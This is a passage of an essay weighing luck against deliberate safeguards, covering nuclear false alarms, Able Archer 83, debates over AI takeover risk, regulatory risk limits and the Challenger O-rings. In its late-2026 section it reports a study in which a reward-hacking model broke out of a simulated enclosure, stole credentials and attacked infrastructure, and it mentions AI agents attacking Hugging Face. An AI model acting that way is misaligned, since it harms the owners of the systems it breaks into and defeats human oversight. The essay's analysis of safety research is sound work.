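High reliability theory, which Sagan tested against the nuclear record, provides the organisational part of the case for control. On aircraft carriers in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley found several people monitoring the same landing, so if one made a mistake, another was likely to notice. During busy periods, decisions passed from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The crews trained continuously because their members changed constantly.

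Karl Weick and his colleagues described a seaman on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the crew diverted every aircraft in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony on deck. By rewarding him for his report despite the disruption, his officers made other sailors more likely to admit their mistakes.

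Redundancy is powerful when the checks are independent. If two checks each miss one false alarm in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will miss one in ten thousand. But if the second check fails one time in ten when the first has failed, perhaps because both depend on the same computer, both will miss one in a thousand. Whether redundancy has made a system safe therefore depends partly on how its failures are related, which people usually discover only when something goes wrong.

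### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike on its way. Screens at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command headquarters showed the same thing. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a launch, and dismissed the alarm within a few minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him. The Air Force later built a separate testing facility to keep simulated attacks from reaching the operational screens again.

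The next failure had a different cause. Early on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards about two hundred. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's screens showed no attack, the Pentagon's display did not match the Strategic Air Command's, and the sensors had again detected nothing. The false warning recurred on 6 June. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar. To test the lines, the system continually sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had been changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD changed the test messages so they no longer resembled a warning and added checks for corrupted data.

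These three alarms are some of the best evidence for control. The people who dismissed them were doing their jobs, using separate sources of information that the organisation had given them for that purpose. Each fault led to a repair. The response also stayed far short of a launch, and starting a bomber's engines is a precaution that a crew can reverse.

The reply is that nobody knows how often the check would fail. Three successes are weak evidence, since a check that failed one time in four would catch three false alarms in a row about 42% of the time. The wider record is more reassuring. A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that over 18 months in 1979 and 1980, NORAD had about 150 false alarms serious enough to need formal evaluation. A check that failed one time in fifty would have only about a 5% chance of catching them all. But at a hundred alarms a year, even a failure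 rate of one in a thousand would let one through every ten years on average. The president and his advisers would then have to catch it, probably within minutes.

The alarms were also not a fair sample of conditions in a severe crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about how likely an attack was. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from a single type of sensor could be enough to produce that warning. Two people who would each doubt an alarm in calm times may also not be independent checks when both expect war.

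### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that Soviet leaders did not mistake the exercise for cover for a surprise attack. In the popular account they did, and the mistake nearly started a real war six weeks after Petrov's alarm.

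Miles traces most of the evidence for the scare to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November and linked them to RYaN, a Soviet project for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack. Nobody has found the telegrams in the archives. Miles found that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project on the use of computers in intelligence analysis. Its designers were arguing about which signs of war to include and did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had yet to be taken.

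The Warsaw Pact's military reports were calm. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise beforehand and noted that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report covered the exercise in barely more than a page. East Germany also had a spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, who saw no sign of preparations for war. Some Soviet forces did raise their alert level, but the Warsaw Pact ended the alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared that the exercise was hiding a first strike would hardly have ended the alert then. The Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, discussed only domestic business at its next meeting.

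If Miles is right, several barriers to war worked. Washington had kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise an order to release the weapons. Espionage also let one side see that the other was not preparing to attack. Miles doesn't deny that the period was tense. That summer, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had warned an American visitor that a miscalculation could lead to war.

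The strongest contrary evidence comes from Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, who saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level. He became convinced that war had been close, and his protest led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. In 1990 the board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. In a letter that the State Department published in 2021, after Miles's article, Perroots said the alert had included preparations by Soviet air units for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Such preparations would have created more ways for a misunderstanding to escalate, though they don't show that the Politburo expected an attack.

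Miles acknowledges that the KGB's archives remain closed and that the East European files are an imperfect substitute. Many of his other witnesses were Soviet officials with reputations to protect. Still, the claim that the Soviet leadership nearly launched a war requires evidence of what the leaders thought, and most of the evidence offered for it is guesswork by Western officials. Miles is more convincing about Moscow's intentions, though the military danger is less certain.

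### Whether a person who overrules an alarm is a barrier

The Chatham House report on close calls attributes several escapes to individuals who often disobeyed protocol, and treats them as evidence of luck. Someone who believes in control can describe the same escapes as the system working. An organisation could send every alarm straight to its leaders. It has a person examine alarms first because some are false, and that person can act as a check only if they are free to say so.

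Some of the reported disobedience is also doubtful. Podvig confirms that Petrov informed his superiors, although The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he breached protocol by not doing so. According to Miles, the General Staff accepted his judgement straight away, which would be odd for commanders primed to expect an attack.

But the argument is too broad if it counts every good decision by an official as control, because any organisation would then get credit for whatever its staff happened to do well. It is more reasonable to ask whether the organisation selected and trained people for this kind of judgement, and whether someone else on duty would probably have judged the same way.

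The NORAD staff easily pass this test. Assessing warnings was their job, they had a procedure for it, and they reached the same conclusion in November and on both nights in June.

President Kennedy's restraint during the Cuban missile crisis is a harder case. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing the missile site responsible if this happened, but he held back. Hatfield calls this "constitutive" luck, meaning luck in a person's traits, and points out that Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how miscalculation led Europe into the First World War. A defender of control can reply that the decision was left to the president so that someone could depart from the plan, and that elections select for judgement. But elections also select for many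 other things, and nobody had arranged for Kennedy to read Tuchman's book.

Perroots's case falls somewhere between control and luck. His job as an Air Force intelligence chief was to interpret what Soviet forces were doing, but the advisory board found that he and his colleagues had acted correctly out of instinct, without guidance on how seriously Moscow might take the threat of an American attack. A different officer with the same training could have recommended matching the Soviet alert. Petrov's case is weaker evidence of control, since his instructions favoured passing the alarm on.

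Human judgement can be a barrier, but this has to be shown in each case. An organisation can also turn a lucky judgement into a barrier afterwards by teaching the next shift to reason in the same way.

Kalanyos (2025), on the other side of the debate, draws a similar distinction in *What Luck Has to Do With It*. He defines nuclear luck as the gap in risk management, where something the safeguards should have stopped gets through but doesn't escalate because of factors outside the planners' calculations. By that definition, Perroots's instinct looks like luck and NORAD's comparison of sensors does not. Able Archer is one of his two cases, but he says that whether decision makers believed they had been lucky matters more to his study than whether they had been. His approach can therefore show how a scare affects policy even if Miles is right that Moscow was calm, but it can't settle how dangerous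 the exercise was.

### Missing cases and exaggerated ones

Both sides are working from an incomplete list of close calls. Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary, with almost no documents on accidents, and relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but he is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. Nobody can be as confident about China, whose nuclear files are almost entirely closed. The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that classification will keep any list of close calls biased and incomplete, so the known cases can only help set a lower bound on the risk.

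Although secrecy hides some incidents, publicity can make others seem more dangerous than they were. Hautecouverture (2026), in *Is there a nuclear world order?*, observes that interest in nuclear weapons has always risen when people perceive an unusual risk of their use, and that people then dramatise the danger. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 may be an example. President Trump said after the ceasefire that "We stopped a nuclear conflict", but Perkovich (2026) reports that specialists on the two countries concluded otherwise. If later lists of near misses include the fighting because of Trump's statement, they will repeat the mistake that Tertrais complains about.

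The two sides also disagree about what to do next. According to Kalanyos, *The False Promise of Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2024), by Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland, criticised the strategist Thomas Schelling for dismissing too quickly the possibility of events that nobody can predict or control. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) called for nuclear-armed states to conduct regular "fail-safe" reviews of their own safeguards. The network wants these reviews to be internal but independent, and asks governments to be more open about their safety mechanisms. That openness matters to the case for control because outsiders have to take a government's reliability on trust if it keeps its failures secret.

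## The view that a plan may count on some luck

The third view accepts that every plan depends on things its makers do not control, and holds that a plan can be worth following even if some of its favourable assumptions may turn out to be false. People have argued for this view most openly when discussing advanced AI. Nobody has yet built an AI system that could take control from humanity, so there are no past close calls to dispute, and the argument is about what to count on in advance.

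The main uncertainty is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers can train a system to behave well when they can check its work, but they don't know whether the same training would be effective for superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

### Karnofsky's case that luck could be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity might avoid an AI takeover without trying very hard, a prospect he called "success without dignity". He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover even if the research fields concerned with existential risk from AI hardly grow and make no very surprising discoveries. This is a modest claim, since a takeover could still be far more likely than not, and it doesn't cover anything else that could go wrong with AI.

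Karnofsky's success story has two stages. In the first, a company builds AI systems of roughly human ability, and they turn out to be safe. Developers first train a system to predict huge amounts of material that people have produced, then use reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that human judges approve of. He thought the prediction training might give a system many humanlike concepts, including the concept of doing what a supervisor hopes it will do. A little reinforcement learning might then be enough to make it act on that concept. The system would also have the concept of fooling its supervisor, but basic audits might make deception too difficult to be worthwhile during training.

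This depends on several conditions that he thought might or might not hold. The rewards have to be accurate, so that a system rarely scores better by deceiving or overpowering the people judging it. It helps if supervisors approve each step of a task, not only the final result. Capable systems also must not naturally develop ambitious goals of their own.

Some precautions could improve the odds with little effort. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, and check a random sample of those arguments in depth. They could search for situations in which a system misbehaves and train it not to. They could also use a system's internal states in training to discourage dishonesty, although this might only teach the system to disguise those states. Karnofsky thought such measures would need luck to work, but not a breakthrough.

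The second stage begins once safe systems exist. Someone may still build a more dangerous one through carelessness or malice, but by then safe systems might greatly outnumber unsafe ones and do much of the research. Karnofsky described three ways misaligned AI might become rare. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that also works on more capable systems. A convincing demonstration of danger might persuade governments to set standards and monitor compliance. Or AI might become so good at finding and repairing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems. In any of these cases, people and aligned systems could then use their greater numbers to keep misaligned AI rare.

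Karnofsky admitted that even a small minority of misaligned systems might cause an existential catastrophe. He also took three objections seriously, though he gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to benefit from a stage of roughly human ability. Even systems at that level might be very hard to build without dangerous goals. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones.

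Together, three such objections can still make failure likely. If each has an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of success, which is still more than 10%, so Karnofsky's conclusion holds. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of success falls to 12.5%, assuming nothing else can go wrong.

### Forecasts and the burden of proof

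Karnofsky argued that anyone who treats an AI takeover as certain, and so says that luck could not be enough, needs a strong argument. He reasoned that a takeover is a fairly specific event and that the absence of special effort is weak evidence about how the future will go.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the alignment problem, thinks instead that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity would have to follow a narrow course to avoid them. In 2022 he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Whether takeover or survival looks like the specific event depends on how one divides up the possible futures, and neither man can settle that by calling one outcome the default.

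A commenter on Karnofsky's essay accepted his starting point but thought it much weaker than Karnofsky did. The commenter wrote that inventors have seldom shown much foresight about the long-term effects of their technology, citing social media and the food industry's part in obesity. The commenter added that a good outcome with AI would require people to solve huge coordination problems as well as avoid an accident.

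The burden-of-proof argument works against certainty, but it can't establish whether the chance of survival is 15% or 60%. It also concerns what to believe, not what a company may do. Someone who wants to run a hazardous plant normally has to show it is safe, even if the neighbours can't prove it will explode.

Karnofsky thought a real chance of getting lucky was a reason to work harder, because extra effort is worth most when events could go many different ways. He did not want his argument to reassure anyone. He expected society to handle AI badly, with fallible alignment methods, standards that companies can game, and reckless people inside even the best companies. But he thought most successful human undertakings look like this up close, including the eradication of smallpox and whatever has prevented nuclear attacks since 1945. He pointed out that a bed net with large holes may still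 keep someone from getting malaria.

### Yudkowsky and the cost of convenient assumptions

Karnofsky was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who had announced on 1 April 2022 that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. Yudkowsky wrote that since survival was impossible, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. When an imagined questioner asked whether this was an April Fool's joke, he first said yes, then told them to decide by working out what was true. His readers mostly took the argument seriously.

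He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, so moving from one chance in a million to two in a million adds about as much dignity as moving from one in three to one in two. On this measure, effort counts however bad the situation is, and giving up is undignified because it lowers the odds.

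Most of the essay's practical advice concerns a tempting way to plan. Suppose a researcher has an alignment method that will work only if AI progress is slow. The researcher reasons that if progress is fast everyone will die anyway, so it makes sense to assume that it is slow. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason like this don't stop at one assumption. The method may also need the leading company to keep its lead, the training to carry over to more capable systems, governments to act on warnings, and nobody to steal the technology. If these five assumptions are independent and each has an even chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

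½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3%

Each of the researcher's five assumptions had at least a 50% chance of being true, but the plan depends on all of them, and they probably won't all hold. Even if each had an 80% chance, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

Yudkowsky also objected that someone who had already assumed a particular miracle would be badly placed to use a different one. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because something unexpectedly went right for people who had faced the facts and were ready to use the opportunity. Desperate schemes also take resources from better work, and he thought many of them do active harm. He thought first impressions in this field are far too hopeful. He claimed that a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working has essentially none, and that one that seems certain even to him might have a 50% chance. He compared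 alignment to rocket prototypes and computer security, where surprises are usually unpleasant, but he had no data to show that estimates should be lowered that much.

The multiplication also depends on how the assumptions are related. If the researcher's first assumption has an even chance of being true, and each of the other four would be 90% likely if it were, the plan has about a 33% chance of working. A plan that needs only one of five independent routes to succeed, each with an even chance, will work about 97% of the time. In Karnofsky's story, both stages must go well, but any one of three developments might be enough for the second. Soares thinks there are many separate routes, but that most of them lead to ruin.

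Yudkowsky was also counting on luck, in a sense, since he hoped that he was wrong about something fundamental and that the error would make the problem easier. He refused to decide in advance what the lucky error would be. Karnofsky named some ways people might get lucky, but he called them only plausible and listed what could go wrong, so he was not making the mistake Yudkowsky described. A company would be making that mistake if it built superintelligence because it believed its own favoured method had to work.

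### What the commenters replied

In the best-known reply to Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter using the name AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the true odds, aiming for a dignified death amounts emotionally to giving up, and that few people would fight as hard for dignity as for survival. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky could have kept his estimate and his logarithmic measure without the language of death, which made neither more accurate. If discouraged people do worse work, the framing lowers the odds of survival, which it was meant to raise.

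The essay had the opposite effect on others. One reader wrote that it and a report on an unsolved part of the alignment problem had finally convinced them to work on alignment. Another defended Yudkowsky with the example of someone who devotes their life to building a time machine and can't bear to give up because the reward would be so large. That person, the reader argued, would do better to accept the evidence and build something possible. A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought that people who refuse to accept defeat may lose touch with reality, while people who accept it may lose the will to work. He advised readers to adopt whichever attitude suited them.

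The same colleague mentioned that most people who work full-time on alignment think doom is far less likely than Yudkowsky does. This disagreement matters more than the argument over tone, because the advice to stop expecting survival depends on how accurate the estimate of doom is, while warnings against convenient assumptions are sound at any level of risk.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since made a stronger version of the complaint about morale. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. This criticism applies to fatalists, but less clearly to Yudkowsky, who told people to keep raising the odds.

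Commenters on Karnofsky's essay discussed whether there had already been some luck. One argued that AI systems had picked up human values from their training data more easily than researchers once feared. Another replied that a system may know in great detail what makes people happy without caring about it. The reply seems right, so progress in teaching systems about values gives only limited support to the first stage of Karnofsky's story.

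### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out the ways humanity might survive. They begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the philosophers describe two ways each could fail. They consider survival over a few thousand years and count a drastic loss of population or human autonomy as destruction.

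The last column of this table applies the distinction between luck and barriers, and is not part of their paper.

| Survival story | What happens | Main obstacle | Is anyone arranging it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build | Rapid progress, with a great deal of talent and money behind it | No. Developers are working to overcome the scientific barriers |
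| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing while the others stop | Partly. People campaign for limits, but nobody arranges the accident that might bring a ban about |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | Competition between people and AI for resources and control | Partly. Researchers work on it, but AI might also turn out harmless without their help |
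| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Small chances of failure accumulate over thousands of years | Yes. It consists of deliberate barriers |

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. They take the probability that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four figures together. They try this for several imaginary forecasters:

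| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does, although their estimates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. A hesitant pessimist who gives every layer between 5% and 25% ends up with a risk of between 32% and 81%. (The preprint gives the lower figure as 24%, which doesn't follow from its inputs.)

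Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who thinks a plateau of either kind is 80% likely must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of working to get the risk down to 5%. None of these inputs is measured, so the calculation mainly shows how confident a person must be to dismiss the danger.

It is also easy to overestimate the later layers. In the oversight row, the question is whether people could control systems that are already extremely powerful and have goals that conflict with human survival. Someone who asks only whether oversight sounds promising in general will probably give too high a figure.

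The technical plateau is the clearest case of luck on the control account. If it happens, humanity will survive because of a fact about science that nobody chose and that the leading companies were trying to overcome. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a case of "incredible good luck", in which powerful AI systems try to destroy humanity and happen to fail every time. They think survival by such luck becomes less likely over time, as it does for someone who keeps playing Russian roulette.

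### Counting on an accident

The cultural plateau depends on a stranger kind of luck. Cappelen and colleagues think governments might agree to a ban after serious reflection, or because AI systems persuaded them to, but focus mostly on accidents. A frightening accident could convince people that AI is dangerous and give rival countries an obvious point at which to stop together.

The accident would have to be the right size. Small accidents are likely but easy to ignore. One that killed half of humanity would surely convince the survivors, but it is much less likely. People would also have to see that AI had caused the accident and that the developers could not have prevented it with a simple repair.

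Preventing accidents could therefore raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city is unharmed, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They recommend preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one avoids real harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

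The historical evidence for this is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship travel, and the accident at Three Mile Island badly damaged the American nuclear industry without injuring anyone. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. Where an accident did turn people against a technology, the effect has not had to last for a thousand years. Preparing for an accident seems sensible, but a plan that needs one relies on a very demanding favourable assumption.

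### What AI researchers were saying in late 2026

The dispute reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed that AI could kill everyone. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He said Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one, though he believed it was trying its best.

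Exame's *Cientista do Claude diz que IA pode acabar com a humanidade* (2026) reports that Hubinger clarified his 10% figure an hour later. He thought the risk from existing models was low, and was worried about superintelligence emerging from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The Financial Express points out that the figure was his own, not Anthropic's. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be just over 1% a year, but Hubinger's explanation implies that most of it lies ahead.

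His estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10% doesn't contradict Karnofsky's estimate that the chance of avoiding takeover is more than 10%. Both could be right. The remark about the missing plan is more revealing, because it means that a leading developer is counting on somebody to find a solution before anyone builds the system that needs it. Other developers are in a similar position. According to the Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not believe that any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed indefinitely.

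The same article describes an experiment that bears on one of Karnofsky's favourable conditions, the accuracy of rewards. Anthropic's researchers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. In later tests of its hacking ability, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. The result shows that inaccurate rewards can teach a model to behave this way, but not how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers set up the flaws on purpose.

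Amodei answered Coxon in a television interview. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reports that he now avoids giving a single probability of disaster, because the outcome depends on what companies and governments choose to do. He thought responsible development and effective oversight could keep the risk very low, while an unchecked race could make it high. He also warned that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge.

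Conditional forecasts like these are useful for deciding what to do, but they leave out how likely people are to do it. Suppose the risk is 1% if everyone acts responsibly and 40% if they race, and the two courses are equally likely. The overall risk is then about 20%. Anyone who quotes only the 1% has made the kind of convenient assumption Yudkowsky warned against.

Coxon criticized Anthropic on similar grounds. In the version of his post published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he said that rushing to solve alignment during a race requires unusual confidence that there is no better course. He thought that accidents that serve as warnings, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July, had made an agreement between American laboratories more feasible. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race.

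Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described the company's favourable assumption in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic looks very good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder than that. Campaigners were harsher. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, published on 18 November 2026, announced a joint statement accusing the company of racing to build the kind of AI that it warns could escape human control.

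Some people outside this circle think avoiding an AI catastrophe takes much less luck than either side supposes. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* cites optimists who point out that earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, mostly failed because people fixed the problems as they appeared. They also argue that even a very capable AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. Their first argument assumes that people will still be able to correct a mistake with AI, which Hubinger and Coxon doubt.

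Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. In a summary of an interview recorded in July 2025, Wiblin reports that Karnofsky gave roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity stays reckless, but stressed that it was taking far more risk than it should. He may not have changed his mind much, because his earlier figure of 10% was a minimum.

Yudkowsky once expected AI to be friendly, but he has not softened the view he took in 2022. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They are therefore trying to bring about the cultural plateau without waiting for an accident.

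## The view that chance is acceptable below a fixed limit

Engineers who design airliners and officials who license nuclear reactors assume that some of what they approve will eventually fail. They limit how often this may happen and require a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong. On this view, a society can reasonably accept chance if it knows roughly how large the danger is and keeps it below a limit set in advance.

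### The limits that regulators use

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE will not accept risks in the top region whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Risks in the bottom region are about as small as those people ignore in daily life. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable, so a company that meets the limit must still look for practicable ways to reduce the risk further. The framework grew out of nuclear power. HSE published the first version of its tolerability document in February 1988, after a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield.

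American reactor regulators worked without such numbers for about two decades. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2025. The commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. One of them limits the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living within a mile of a plant to 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* converts this limit to 5 in 10 million a year.

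The aviation limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure or combination of failures that would probably destroy the aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit comes from dividing an overall target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours by about 100, the assumed number of failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft.

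| Regulator | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | A worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | The risk of death that an activity imposes on a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| HSE | The level below which an individual's risk of death is "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1 million a year |
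| NRC | Prompt death in a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| NRC | A large release of radioactive material (proposed guideline) | 1 in 1 million per year of reactor operation |
| Aviation authorities | Each catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

These limits all allow some accidents. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year with every aircraft exactly at the overall target, they would lose an average of five aircraft a year to system failures. In 1983 the NRC also had a trial limit of one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation, but left it out of the final policy. A hundred reactors at that limit would have an average of one large core melt a century. Anyone proposing a limit for a dangerous technology therefore has to say whether it applies to one machine, one company or the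 whole world.

The limits are also less scientific than they look. To set its figure for accidents that kill 50 people, HSE used the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and concedes that the individual limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate among British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

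A limit on individual risk is especially misleading when everyone might die at once. If a technology had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody, each person's risk would be exactly at the British limit for the public, but the chance of human extinction within a century would be about 1%. After ordinary industrial deaths, survivors can close the factory or change the rules, which would be impossible after extinction.

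### What makes a margin robust

Engineers often express a margin as a safety factor, which is the load at which something fails divided by the greatest load they expect it to bear. If a rope breaks at 600 kilograms and they expect it to lift at most 200, its safety factor is three. The safety factor is meaningful only if the engineers know both loads.

Engineers usually find out how much load a structure can bear by breaking it. Aircraft structures have to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 until they snapped at 1.54 times that load. When Airbus did the same with its A380 in 2006, a wing broke slightly short of the required load, and the company had to strengthen the design. No passenger flight would have come near either load, so years of uneventful flying could not have shown how far the wings were from breaking.

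A margin can also consist of independent barriers. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told manufacturers that a single failure should not prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. It warned that one protective technique alone is "seldom adequate". A backup may also fail without anyone noticing, leaving the crew with one barrier when they believe they have two. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules for this situation by requiring manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

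The rest of a margin is an allowance for ignorance. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety listed reasons why risk calculations are unreliable, including variable data, poorly understood physics and analyses that inevitably leave something out. It told the regulators to apply "sufficient margins" to cover these limitations. A designer who reduces a margin because the calculated risk is low therefore removes protection against an error in that calculation.

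### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report about how NASA had judged the risk beforehand.

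NASA already knew that hot gas sometimes eroded the rings. On a flight a year earlier, the erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. Engineers had found in experiments that a ring did not fail until they cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

Feynman replied with the example of a bridge designed to carry a certain load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge is still standing but has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

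NASA had calculated the safety factor with the wrong divisor. The divisor should be the greatest load that engineers expect, but NASA used the erosion measured on one flight, a third of the ring's radius. The designers had not expected the rings to erode. Nobody understood why some flights caused more erosion than others, so there was no reason to expect erosion on the next flight to stop at the same depth. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve drawn through scattered data, and some of the measured depths were twice what the curve predicted.

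The second ring in each joint was not a fully independent barrier either, because both rings were made of the same rubber and exposed to the same cold. On the morning of the launch the temperature was just above freezing, much colder than at any previous launch, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape and close a gap.

The rubber left on the earlier flight did hold back the gas, but nothing in the design had limited the erosion, and it could easily have gone deeper. When officials called the leftover rubber a safety factor, they described luck as a safety margin. They also treated a warning as reassurance, since erosion in a part that should not erode is evidence that the designers have misunderstood something.

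Feynman found a similar gap between NASA's estimates of the overall risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, the second being Columbia in 2003.

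### A "comfortable" chance of destroying the Earth

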